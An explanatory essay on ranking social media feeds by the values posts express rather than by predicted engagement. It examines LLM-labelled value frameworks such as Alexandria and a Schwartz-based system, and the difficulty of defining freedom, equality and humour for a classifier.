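# Turning Human Values into Ranking Criteria for Social Media Feeds

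## How feeds are ranked and where values enter

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees when they open Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter) or a similar service. Few users could read every post waiting for them, so the platform's software ranks the posts, and the ranking largely determines which ones they see. The big platforms mainly use engagement ranking, which orders posts by predicted clicks, likes, replies, shares or viewing time.

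A group of researchers centred on Stanford University has been working since 2023 on ranking by another criterion, the values that posts express. They use "value" broadly, to cover political principles such as equality, personal goals such as wealth, and qualities that people like in a post, such as humour. They rank posts by value expression, the degree to which a post conveys support for a value. This is separate from the values a person holds, since people read, share and even write posts that support things they care little about.

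### The steps of a feed ranker

Facebook and X both publish accounts of how their rankers work, and the basic structure is the same in each. The software first gathers an inventory, the set of posts that can be ranked for one user at one moment. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* page, updated in June 2026, Facebook's inventory holds posts from the user's friends, Pages and groups, minus those that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. A lightweight model then cuts it to about 500 posts. X (2026), in the notes to its published code, describes a wider inventory that combines recent posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers that a search model picks because they match the user's past engagement. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked author.

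The software then predicts how the user would react to each post. X uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to estimate the probability of each of 15 actions from the user's history of likes, replies and shares. Eleven of the actions suggest interest, such as liking, replying, reposting and lingering on the post. The other four suggest dislike: marking the post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author, and reporting the post. According to Meta's guide to ranking, Facebook has more than 100 prediction models, a few of which predict survey answers, such as whether the user would call a post "worth your time".

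A weighted sum turns the predictions into one number. In X's notation,

Final Score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i)),

where P(action_i) is the predicted probability of action i and the weight sets how much that action counts. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them sinks. The software sorts the posts by score and shows the highest, with some corrections for variety: X lowers the scores of an author who keeps turning up, and Facebook avoids running several videos in a row.

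The probabilities are estimates, and engineers can check them against what users go on to do. Nothing in the data fixes the weights. Somebody at the company has to choose them, or choose the target for tuning them. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, point out. Two posts with invented probabilities show how much can hang on such a number:

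| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, equal weights | Score, replies × 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

Post A comes first with equal weights, but post B comes first with the heavier weight on replies, even though the predictions are the same. Any published set of weights describes a feed only at one point in time because platforms change them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted when it examined Twitter's formula.

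Upranking posts of a given kind means moving them higher in the feed, and downranking means moving them lower, which is milder than deleting them. Reranking means reordering posts that a platform's own algorithm has already selected. Outsiders can do this with just a browser extension, so most research on value-ranked feeds uses reranking.

### Is engagement ranking neutral?

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) argues that engagement ranking favours some values over others, even though no editor chooses them. The argument is roughly that a ranker has to put something first, and whatever raises a post's score is in effect its definition of a good post. In engagement ranking, the score adds up one person's likely reactions to a post, which track what that person enjoys, finds stimulating or chooses to do. The feed therefore favours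 personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation, and its formula has no term for anything that concerns people as a group, such as the health of a democracy or the strength of a local community.

The same preference appears when a platform tests a change to its ranker. Bernstein and colleagues list the main yardsticks as daily users, monthly users and sessions per day, all of which count individuals returning to the app. They recall that Facebook once tried downranking posts that its users had judged "bad for the world", and dropped the change because people used Facebook less. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* reports that Meta still cited usage on a 2026 earnings call, where it said its largest ranking update yet for Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised Instagram sessions by 15 basis points, or 0.15 per cent.

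It is hard to dispute this argument's claim that every order reflects some idea of which posts deserve to come first. Even newest-first order favours whoever posts most. But which values an engagement feed favours is a factual question, and Bernstein and colleagues answered it by looking at the signals that go into the score, without measuring the posts the feed showed. Epstein and colleagues did measure the posts on X, and found a more mixed pattern than a simple tilt towards the individual.

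Platforms argue that engagement reveals what people want. Meta writes that sharing a post can indicate that the person found it valuable, but it grants that no single prediction is a perfect gauge and says this is why it combines so many. In February 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a Los Angeles court of his "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more", according to Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026). The case was brought by a woman who says that her early use of social media addicted her. The Daily Journal reported that he also told the court that time spent is a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable.

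That assumption is that people use a thing more if they value it. A ranker has to infer the reverse, that people value what they use, and this inference fails whenever people use something for another reason. The plaintiff's lawyer raised this problem when he asked whether people also tend to use a thing more if it is addictive, and Zuckerberg said he did not think that applied. Anger is a less dramatic example. People reply to posts they agree with and to posts that infuriate them, and Bernstein complains in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms treat both as a desire for more of the same.

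In September 2026, while Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt their users to turn ranking off, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters what happens in a newest-first feed. He said engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent, satisfaction scores drop steeply, and companies and publishers crowd out everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that the Australian bill is meant to reduce time on the platform. That answers the point about engagement but not the one about satisfaction scores, which are better evidence because they don't merely count use. But Mosseri's comparison is only with a newest-first feed, so it gives no information about a feed ranked by some other criterion.

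Research outside the companies suggests that what people do on a feed differs from what they say they want, at least for some kinds of post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts selected by Twitter's engagement ranking with those in newest-first order. Users only slightly preferred the engagement-ranked posts overall, and were less likely to prefer the political ones, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found a similar gap in an experiment on recommendations. People were more likely to take up and enjoy recommendations based on what they actually choose, but those based on what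 they would ideally choose left them feeling better off and more willing to pay for the service and to come back. Zuckerberg may therefore be right that people return to what they value, but clicks may still be a poor measure of what that is.

Even if engagement revealed exactly what each user wants, a ranking based on it would not be neutral. Giving each user what they want is itself a value, and a respectable one, but it leaves out how a post affects other people.

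### What a language model adds

Ranking posts by equality or humour requires a number for how strongly each post expresses that quality. Platforms get engagement data whenever users click, but users don't routinely label posts by the values they express. One older method was to count words from a list, which Bernstein and colleagues call easily derailed by the way people actually use language. For example, a sarcastic post about freedom still contains the word "freedom". Another was to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on posts that people had labelled by hand. This had to be repeated for every new value.

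A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, makes that repeated training unnecessary. It can rate a post against a written definition, so a designer who wants a different value can write a different definition. Bernstein and colleagues give an example from work on antidemocratic attitudes, in which the model rates a post's "support for partisan violence" from 1 to 3. The prompt (the text given to the model) defines this as willingness to use violent tactics against supporters of the other party, gives examples such as sending threatening messages, and lists the features to look for: support for violence, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with none of these gets a 1. A post with name-calling or exaggeration but no support for violence gets a 2, and a post with all of them gets a 3.

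The wording came from a survey scale that social scientists had already tested. This follows the method Bernstein and colleagues propose, which is to take a concept that social science has clearly defined, turn it into a prompt, check the model's ratings against human ones, and put the result into the ranker. The check matters because a prompt can fail to cover some posts. Read literally, the prompt on partisan violence has no rating for a post that supports violence calmly, without insults or exaggeration, but the model will still return a number for it.

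Commercial feeds already take some instructions in ordinary language. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that, since October 2026, Facebook users have been able to use a chatbot prompt to say what they want to see more or less of. The tool works mainly on topics and interests, but a post's topic does not determine which values it expresses. A post about football, for example, may support equality, mock it or have nothing to do with it.

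### From framework to feed

Designers start with a value framework, a published list of values with definitions, often from psychology. They operationalise a value such as equality, which means making it measurable, by adapting its definition until a model can apply it to a single post. The model then gives every post in the inventory a value label, for example 0 if the post does not express equality, 1 if it does so weakly and 2 if strongly. The user, or whoever controls the feed, sets a value weight, usually between -1 and 1, where a negative weight downranks posts that express the value. The software multiplies each label by its weight, adds the products to get a score for each post, and sorts the posts by score. If a user gives equality a weight of 1 and humour a weight of 0.5, a post labelled 2 for equality and 1 for humour scores 2.5 and ranks above a joke labelled 0 for equality and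 2 for humour, which scores 1.

The arithmetic is the same as in X's own formula, but value labels replace the predicted reactions. Bernstein and his co-authors stress in Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) that platforms already weight and add up many components, and that a value could be one more.

Defining a value and labelling posts for it are the harder steps, and the difficulty differs for freedom, equality and humour. Both sides of an argument over gun control can appeal to freedom. People who agree that equality matters may mean equal treatment or equal results. Humour is hardly a principle, and a joke that one reader finds funny can bore or offend another.

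Two systems with detailed public documentation carry out the whole chain. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that reranks X's "For You" feed by any of 78 values drawn from six frameworks. The extension collects about 70 posts, a language model scores each from 0 to 2 for the values the user has switched on, and the reordered feed appears after five to ten seconds on average.

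*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses a single framework, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values. His theory also covers which values conflict with each other. A single prompt to OpenAI's model GPT-4o returns a label from 0 to 6 for each of the 19 values, and the labels are combined with weights from -1 to 1 to rank posts.

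Both systems rerank posts that X's algorithm has already selected with engagement as a goal. If X leaves a post about equality out of the "For You" feed, neither system can add it, however much weight the user gives to equality.

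## Choosing a list of values that posts can express

Ranking posts by values requires a list of values, and many exist. Alexandria combines six published frameworks, and the system of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues uses a seventh, Schwartz's. These frameworks were designed to describe individuals, countries, platforms or online communities, not single posts. A designer therefore has to decide which values a post can express, and what to do when two frameworks list nearly the same value.

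### What each framework measures

Three of Alexandria's sources are classics of psychology. Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey has 36 values. Half are goals in life, such as freedom or a world at peace, and half are ways of behaving, such as being honest or cheerful. Respondents rank each half by importance, so the survey measures one person's priorities. As Kolluri and colleagues recount, Rokeach gathered the goals from several hundred sources, including graduate students and a sample of 100 people in one city. He picked the ways of behaving from a list of 555 words for personality traits.

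Abraham Maslow developed his hierarchy of needs, a theory of motivation, mainly from clinical practice. Alexandria uses a version with eight needs, from food and sleep up to helping other people fulfil themselves. A need isn't quite a value, since everybody needs sleep whether or not they consider it an ideal.

Geert Hofstede compared countries by looking for patterns in national averages from more than 100,000 questionnaires that IBM gave its staff. One of his dimensions, power distance, is the degree to which a society accepts that power is unequal. A country's average is a poor guide to any one person who lives there, and measuring how much power distance a single post expresses is a further step from the national level.

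The other three sources deal with the internet. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) covers the software that picks posts, news, films or songs for each user. It defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Stray and colleagues combined four earlier lists, including a survey of AI ethics documents and a large BBC study of its users, and added ideas from virtue ethics, the ethics of care and African philosophy. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, then rated and discussed the draft. The final list has 31 values, each with ways to measure it and, in nearly every case, a design change that might promote it. Stray and colleagues say they were not looking for universal values. They had the most difficulty finding definitions less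 vague than "do good" but broader than a single metric.

Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) asked Reddit members what they value in subreddits, the thousands of separate communities that make up the site. They sorted 1,481 answers from 212 people, covering 627 subreddits, into 29 categories under nine themes, such as quality of content, trust, size and moderators. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) praises the quality of this work but objects that there were few questionnaires and that the respondents may not be typical.

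Ge and Gretzel (2018) studied only how people respond to tourism boards on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They built their taxonomy from 570 posts by these boards and 3,137 responses. Most of its entries are things people do in a reply, such as asking for a better deal, correcting a mistake or adding a joke. Alexandria's "Adding humor" comes from this taxonomy.

### Schwartz's circle

Shalom Schwartz's theory is about the basic motives behind people's choices. He treats a value as a standard that holds across situations, so that honesty matters to an honest person among friends, colleagues and strangers alike. This separates values from norms and attitudes, which belong to particular settings. The latest version of the theory has 19 values, and a questionnaire of 57 items measures how much weight a person gives to each. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave most of them plainer names for their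 users:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility |
| Self-transcendence | caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive. Caring and equality, for example, both concern the good of other people. Values on opposite sides conflict, because acting on one tends to get in the way of the other. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Someone who puts achievement first must sometimes neglect caring, and someone who prizes tradition must sometimes give up independence of thought. Pleasure, reputation and humility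 each sit on a border between two groups.

A single post can support two values on opposite sides of the circle, for instance by praising a self-made millionaire who gave away their fortune. The theory is about people's motives, and it predicts only that a person who ranks one of these values high will tend to rank the other low.

### Three filters

Kolluri and colleagues started with every value in their six frameworks and removed those that failed any of three tests. A value had to concern the content of a post, it had to be identifiable from one post alone, and its label could not depend heavily on who was reading. Two members of the team applied the tests separately and then settled their differences. Merging similar values, which came later, cut the list again:

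| Framework | What it describes | Original values | After filters | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach | A person's priorities | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Maslow | What motivates people | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Hofstede | Differences between countries | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Stray and colleagues | What recommender systems should respect or promote | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Weld, Zhang and Althoff | What people want from a Reddit community | 29 | 9 | 6 |
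| Ge and Gretzel | How people respond to tourism boards on Weibo | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | | 146 | 111 | 78 |

The main text of the Alexandria paper gives the starting total as 145, apparently because it counts 30 values in Stray's list where the appendix counts 31.

The table's rows are less reliable than its totals. The published library attributes eight values on Stray's list, including duty, labour and mental health, to the Weibo taxonomy, so Stray's list probably lost fewer values in merging than the table suggests. The library also attributes freedom, equality, family security and a world at peace to Hofstede, although all four are items in Rokeach's survey. These attributions don't affect the labels. But Kolluri and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing the full library with each framework on its own, and its "Hofstede" group seems to have had several of Rokeach's values to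 choose from.

The excluded values illustrate each test. "Control over your recommender" describes a platform, so a post can't express it. "Diversity of content" describes a set of posts rather than a single post. "Personal preferences" differ from reader to reader, and engagement models already predict them. The Reddit framework lost the most categories, 20 of 29, because a community's size and moderators are not properties of a post.

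These exclusions remove much of what critics of engagement ranking want. A feed could consist entirely of posts praising tolerance and still come from one political camp. To rank for diversity, the software would have to score each post based partly on the posts above it, as X already does to avoid repeating authors, but Alexandria scores each post separately. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that accounting for the values of a whole feed would require access to all the posts the platform's algorithm considered.

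Some values passed the filters only with a changed meaning. Stray and colleagues use "diversity" for both a varied set of sources and the variety of human cultures. The library keeps only the second meaning, respect for cultural differences. Stray and colleagues also say that platforms should help users protect their mental health, which is an effect on the reader. In the library, this value becomes a property of the post, that it promotes psychological well-being. A feed full of advice on coping with anxiety would score high even if reading it made no one less anxious.

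The appendix to the Alexandria paper is inconsistent about factual accuracy. It gives accuracy as an example of a value that was dropped because checking it takes evidence from outside the post, but it also lists "Accuracy (factuality)" among the final 78 values. The list matches what users saw, since 21 of the 44 people who tried the full library gave accuracy a weight.

There was a good reason to drop accuracy. Alexandria gives the model a post, a definition and an instruction to make its best guess if it doesn't know. The model may recognise a well-known falsehood from its training, but it can't check a claim about this morning's news. It can tell whether a post sounds careful, for example because it names a source, so an invented statistic with an official-sounding source could get a higher label than a true remark with no source. People who uprank accuracy presumably want true posts,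 which this label can't guarantee.

Community norms raise a similar problem. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) used a language model to name qualities that might explain why 16,000 Reddit comments were highly upvoted. The results matched 11 of the 29 categories in Weld, Zhang and Althoff's framework. They concluded that five of the framework's nine themes can't be detected from the text of a comment: size, technical features, diversity, moderators and adherence to norms. They included adherence to norms because a model would need the community's rules to judge it. Alexandria nevertheless keeps "Adherence to Norms" and applies it on X, where most posts don't belong to a community with its own rules. The library also keeps "Spam, Reposts, Bots", though recognising a repost requires access to the original.

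The test for subjectivity requires the most judgement. It excluded personal preferences but kept humour, beauty and quality of content, about which readers also differ. Some qualities depend on the reader more than others. When two people checked a sample of the model's answers for Goyal and colleagues, they disagreed most about whether a comment was "relatable". Excluding that quality raised their agreement from 0.61 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Before finalising the list, designers could measure disagreement in this way and drop any value that exceeds a set limit.

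### Merging similar values

The 111 remaining values overlapped heavily. Some of the overlap arose because the researchers behind the frameworks had read one another's work. For example, Stray and colleagues take part of their definition of tradition from Schwartz. To find overlapping labels, Kolluri and colleagues collected about 480 posts from the feeds of each of 100 X users, had the model label them for all 111 values, and drew a sample of 100 posts for each value. They then calculated the correlation between every pair of values, which is 1 when two labels always occur together and 0 when they are unrelated. If a pair reached 0.6, they kept the first value and dropped the second, which removed 33 values in total.

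Two values that occur together need not be the same value. If a label is simply present or absent, the correlation between values A and B is

r = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the shares of posts that express each value and p_AB is the share that express both. Suppose that each value appears in 100 of 1,000 posts. A correlation of 0.6 then means that 64 posts express both, while 36 express only A and another 36 express only B. After the merger, a user who cares about B and not A can no longer ask for those last 36 posts, and will get the 36 that express only A.

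Alexandria, for example, merged Rokeach's "happiness" into "cheerful" because the labels for the two correlated strongly. Rokeach had classed happiness as a goal of life and cheerfulness as a way of behaving. Most cheerful posts probably express happiness, but a quiet post about recovering from a long illness can express happiness without being cheerful.

Merging also removed one of a pair of opposites. One of Hofstede's dimensions runs from indulgence, the free enjoyment of life, to restraint, and only restraint remained after the merging. Users can downrank restraint, but that doesn't bring indulgent posts to the top, because a post that expresses neither ranks just as high.

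The rule still has practical advantages. One model produced all the labels, so a high correlation may mean that it can't distinguish between two definitions. In that case, separate sliders for the two values would give users a choice that has no effect on the feed. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that a shorter list is easier to use, that designers can change the threshold, and that people could review the mergers by hand. Such a review seems necessary, because a correlation of 0.6 could mean that the values are synonyms, that the model is confused, or that two distinct values often appear in the same posts.

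The result can also depend on the order in which the software goes through the values. For example, knowledge and helpfulness might correlate at 0.65, helpfulness and care at 0.65, and knowledge and care at only 0.3. These numbers are invented but plausible enough, since helpful posts often inform and often show concern, while many informative posts show no concern for anyone.

- If the software starts with knowledge, it drops helpfulness. Knowledge and care are too weakly related to merge, so both stay.
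- If it starts with helpfulness, it drops knowledge and care, and only helpfulness stays.

The posts, labels and threshold are the same, yet one library has two values and the other has one. The values themselves don't justify the difference. In the second library, someone who wants informative posts has to ask for helpful ones and gets caring ones too.

Goyal and colleagues had a similar problem but merged keywords by meaning instead. Their model had produced 249 different keywords for comments from 2016 and 393 for comments from 2022. They used software that turns each word into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words with related meanings. They then grouped each year's keywords into 100 clusters and corrected the clusters by hand, which left 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. This method doesn't merge two values merely because they appear in the same posts. But opposites such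 as "polite" and "rude" often get similar numbers because people use them in similar sentences, so the correction by hand matters here too.

### A large library or a structured system

Alexandria and the Schwartz system are both designed for pluralism, the idea that a feed should make room for many values, but they reflect different understandings of it. Alexandria offers a large collection of values and states no relations between them, while the Schwartz system offers a small set meant to be complete, together with a theory of which values conflict. The research teams overlap, with Jahanbakhsh, Zhao, Piccardi and Bernstein working on both papers.

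A library of values from several frameworks is useful because no single framework has a strong enough case to be used alone. Frameworks divide up values differently, and so do people, so a user who finds one version of an idea too vague may recognise another. Kolluri and colleagues do not claim that their six sources are the best available, and they designed their method so that others could add more. A library can also include things that matter on social media but fall outside a theory of basic motives. For example, Schwartz's list has no entry for humour, and its closest entry is pleasure. In interviews, 10 of 12 users preferred the full library to the single framework they had tried first.

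The argument for a structured system begins with trade-offs, which are unavoidable when ranking by several values because only one post can come first. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that Alexandria has no information about which values conflict. A user can uprank both individualism and collectivism, which are opposite ends of a single dimension in Hofstede's work, and the extension treats them as unrelated. Stray and colleagues likewise insist that the values on their own list can't be discussed in isolation. Their example is free expression, which conflicts with safety when some users' speech makes others feel threatened. Alexandria borrowed entries from this list but did not include the conflicts between them.

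Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also doubt that adding entries will ever produce a complete list, since one research project has catalogued more than 200,000 values, rights and duties. They aim instead to cover the main directions in which values differ, and treat most specific values as special cases of Schwartz's 19. Some participants in the Alexandria study asked for posts about building great wealth, and the researchers found nothing in the full library to match. Schwartz's list does include wealth, even though it is about a quarter as long, which supports the approach taken by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues.

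In practice the Schwartz system makes little use of its structure. Labelling all 19 values in one prompt lets the model take related values into account, but the score is the same kind of weighted sum as Alexandria's. Users set each slider independently, so they can give both tradition and independent thought the highest weight. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues concede that this design hid some of the conflicts between values.

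They did check whether users followed the circle without being told to. For 47 people who could move every slider, they compared the distance between two values on the circle with the product of the weights that the person gave them. The average correlation was −0.15, which is weak, but they read it as a sign that people favour neighbouring values together and avoid combining opposites. However, their formula gives neighbours a distance of 1 and opposites −1, so a negative correlation would mean that people tend to combine opposites. Their reading holds only if they calculated distance the other way round from how they describe it.

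For a user today, the main difference between the two systems is which values they offer. Schwartz's theory would matter more if the software used it, for example by placing opposed values at the two ends of one slider or by warning a user who upranks both. A library could do the same if its designers recorded which values conflict, but 78 values make 3,003 pairs, and for most of them the designers would have no theory to guide them. This is the strongest reason to start from Schwartz's system, provided that designers build the conflicts into the controls.

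### Values, topics and judgements of quality

Alexandria lists freedom and equality alongside humour and offensive content, and will accept any concept defined concretely enough to label. Kolluri and colleagues see an advantage in this breadth because someone can uprank "progress" to see posts about social change and "adding humor" to keep the feed light. They also worry that, without a clear line between values and topics, the library's entries could gradually become no different from filters for sport or pop culture.

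Schwartz's definition helps to distinguish a value from a topic, which is only what a post is about. If a value is a standard that holds across situations, posts on almost any topic can support or oppose it.

Some entries, such as "national security" and "environmental sustainability", are hard to classify because they name both a principle and a subject in the news. A post that mocks recycling is about the environment but against sustainability. If the model scores posts by subject, a user who upranks sustainability will get posts that ridicule it. The Schwartz system guards against this by giving a 0 to any post that contradicts a value. Alexandria checks only whether a post "reflects" the value, which makes it easier to confuse the value with the topic.

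Judgements of quality, such as "Quality of Content" and "Usefulness", concern how good a post is, whatever values it supports. An argument against equality, for example, can be as well written as an argument for it. *VASTU* (2026), a study of how well language models recognise what communities value, notes that surveys of users and moderators find a common wish for good content. But platforms already try to predict quality, as Facebook does by predicting survey answers.

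Humour belongs with the qualities, since a joke can serve any cause. It is also one of the most widely rewarded qualities. Goyal and colleagues found it among the highly upvoted comments in all 80 subreddits they studied in 2016, and in all but one, a legal advice forum, in 2022. This is good evidence that people enjoy humour, but since upvotes are a form of engagement, it doesn't show that engagement ranking neglects humour.

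Much of the library fits none of these descriptions. "Asking for clarification", "soliciting input" and "committing" (promising to do something) come from the Weibo taxonomy and describe what a post does. They are probably easier to identify than equality, but they reveal little about what the writer cares about.

The scoring formula works the same way for every entry on the list, and users may be glad to have them all. But the kind of entry matters for the claim that value ranking supplies something feeds now lack. Facebook's users can already ask for more posts on a topic, and engagement ranking can already be expected to favour a good joke. The claim is strongest for principles such as freedom and equality, but people also disagree most about what those principles mean.

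## Defining freedom, equality and humour for a classifier

Alexandria gives the language model each value's name and a one-line definition, but nothing more about what the designers meant. When a user upranks freedom, that definition largely determines which posts count as expressing it.

Kolluri and colleagues use definitions of freedom and equality that are credited to Hofstede but are close to Rokeach's, as given in a teaching copy of the *Rokeach Values Survey*. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use a third set of definitions.

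| | Rokeach's survey | Alexandria | Schwartz-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | "independence and free choice" | "Independence and the ability to make free choices" | Two values: freedom "to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities" and freedom "to determine one's own actions" |
| Equality | "brotherhood and equal opportunity for all" | "Equal opportunity and fairness for all" | "Commitment to equality, justice, and protection for all people" |
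| Humour | No entry | "Incorporating humor in non-humorous contexts" | No entry |

Rokeach's definitions could be vague because he asked people to rank values by importance. Each person could understand "free choice" in their own way, and the ranking would still show how much they cared about it. A classifier needs a more precise definition because it has to sort posts, including posts by people who understand freedom differently from the user.

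### Freedom

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative from positive liberty. People have negative liberty to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they could otherwise do. They have positive liberty to the extent that they are their own masters. A compulsive gambler whom nobody keeps out of the casino has plenty of negative liberty but may have little positive liberty. Berlin took both ideas seriously but feared that rulers would abuse the positive one by claiming to know what people "really" want and forcing it on them in the name of freedom.

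Rokeach's "free choice" fits the negative reading of freedom. Alexandria's "ability to make free choices" leans towards the positive one, because people can lack an ability without anyone interfering with them. A model that gives weight to the word "ability" should label a post for freedom if it calls for free buses for people who can't afford the fare. Many libertarians would object that nobody was stopping these people from travelling, and that the taxes to pay for the buses make everyone else less free. Kolluri and colleagues probably didn't mean to take a position on this, and may well have added the word by accident.

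The Schwartz-based system has a different gap, because both of its kinds of freedom concern running one's own life. A post campaigning for a jailed journalist's release is about someone else's freedom, so it may fit better under that system's "Equality", which includes justice for all people.

### Equality

Alexandria's definition replaces Rokeach's "brotherhood" with "fairness" and keeps equal opportunity. It omits the main alternative, equality of outcome, such as people having similar incomes. A post demanding a wealth tax to narrow the gap between rich and poor is at most indirectly about opportunity. It could still qualify under "fairness", since many people think large gaps are unfair, but so could a post demanding a flat tax because everyone should pay the same rate.

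Equal opportunity can mean the same rules for everyone or the same chance for everyone. In *The Idea of Equality* (1962), Bernard Williams imagined a society that gives great prestige to its warriors, who have always come from rich families. Reformers open the job to anyone who passes a test of strength, but the rich still get nearly all the places because the poor are too badly fed to pass. The reform applies the same rules to everyone, but the poor have little more chance of becoming warriors than before.

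The economist Amartya Sen called his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* because people who favour equality still have to say what should be equal. It might be income, well-being, or what people are able to do, and making one of these equal often leaves another unequal. For example, a wheelchair user and someone who can walk may have the same income, but the wheelchair user can do less with it because getting around costs more. Sen's answer was basic capabilities, such as being able to move about and to feed oneself. A post asking for extra money for wheelchair users therefore supports equality on his view, but opposes it according to someone who thinks the state should pay everyone the same.

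The Schwartz-based definition covers much more than opportunity or income. To show the model how to label, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues include two posts that they scored themselves. One announces a White House programme of research on women's health. The other is an eyewitness account of a war and describes the killing of a child carrying a white flag. Both get 5 out of 6 for Equality. The war report fits "protection for all people", but it has little to do with equal opportunity. The mismatch comes from the name "Equality", which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose as a plainer title for what Schwartz calls "universal concern". The new name is misleading, because someone who turns up Equality hoping for posts about unequal pay will also get posts about civilian deaths.

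### Humour

Alexandria's definition of humour contains the word "humor", so its application depends on how the model already interprets that word. The definition also covers only jokes in "non-humorous contexts". This restriction makes sense for the replies to tourism boards that Ge and Gretzel (2018) classified in *A taxonomy of value co-creation on Weibo*. If a board posts a solemn description of a temple, a joking reply adds humour that the post lacked.

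Taken literally, this definition leaves out stand-up comedy, where the context is already humorous. Yet Kolluri and colleagues matched one interviewee's enjoyment of "seeing stand-up bits" to "Adding humor". The taxonomy also had an entry called "Reinitiating humor", which, judging by its name, covered jokes in reply to other jokes. Kolluri and colleagues dropped it because its labels correlated strongly with those for "Adding humor". This suggests that the model labelled anything funny under both entries, largely regardless of context. If so, users get the comedy they want only because the model applies the definition loosely.

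A better definition could draw on incongruity theory, one of the main theories of humour, which traces amusement to a mismatch between what people expect and what they get. Take the joke "My grandfather left me his sense of direction. I'm still looking for the lawyer's office." The first sentence leads readers to expect a useful inheritance, and the second shows that it was worthless. A model can look for this kind of mismatch.

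But a mismatch between what people expect and what happens, such as a cancelled flight, isn't always funny. Readers have to enjoy the mismatch, which depends on whether they understand the reference and whether the joke is at their expense. A model can usually tell from the post alone whether the writer is trying to be funny, so "the writer is trying to make readers laugh" would be a workable definition. Users who uprank humour might still not find the posts funny.

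### Does defining freedom mean taking a side?

People disagree about what freedom and equality mean, while people who laugh at different jokes can still agree on what a joke is. W. B. Gallie described this kind of disagreement in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He imagined a championship whose title goes to the team that plays best, with no agreed rule for judging. Some fans care most about speed and others about control, and each group can give good reasons for calling its own team the true champions.

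Gallie thought some concepts work like this title. Calling something by the concept's name praises it, but the thing praised has several parts, and people disagree about which matter most. The concept's meaning also changes with circumstances, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie added that the rival sides must all look back to a shared original example, and that their competition may help sustain its achievement. His examples included democracy and social justice. William Connolly later applied the idea to freedom in *The Terms of Political Discourse* (1974).

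Applied to a classifier, the argument runs as follows:

1. A label for freedom depends on a definition, and a single label can apply only one.
2. Rival definitions of freedom give different labels to some posts.
3. The rivalry is political, since people defend a definition partly because of the laws and policies it would support.
4. No neutral test can show which definition is correct.
5. A designer who chooses one definition for everybody therefore takes a side, at least on the posts where the definitions disagree.

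If a designer gave the model only the word "freedom" to avoid choosing a definition, the model would still, in effect, apply a definition learned in training, which nobody could read or correct.

The post about free buses shows that definitions can classify the same post differently, but not how often this happens. A post celebrating a hostage's release is about freedom under almost any definition, and neither research team measured how many posts are harder to classify than that. The harder posts are probably mostly political, where taking a side matters most.

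The claim that no neutral test exists is easier to dispute. In *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967), Gerald MacCallum argued that all talk of freedom has the same form: someone is free from some obstacle to do or become something. On this view Berlin's two concepts are one, and people disagree only about which obstacles and goals matter. MacCallum may be right, but to label the post about buses, the classifier still needs a rule for whether an unaffordable fare counts as an obstacle, and the two sides disagree about that.

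Some researchers are more confident about definitions. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026), which labels Schwartz's values in debates on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, calls social-science definitions "precise constructs" that allow models to label posts much as people do. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues make a similar claim. But even if people and the model agreed perfectly on which posts match "the ability to make free choices", this would show only that they read the phrase the same way. A libertarian could share that reading and still deny that the phrase defines freedom.

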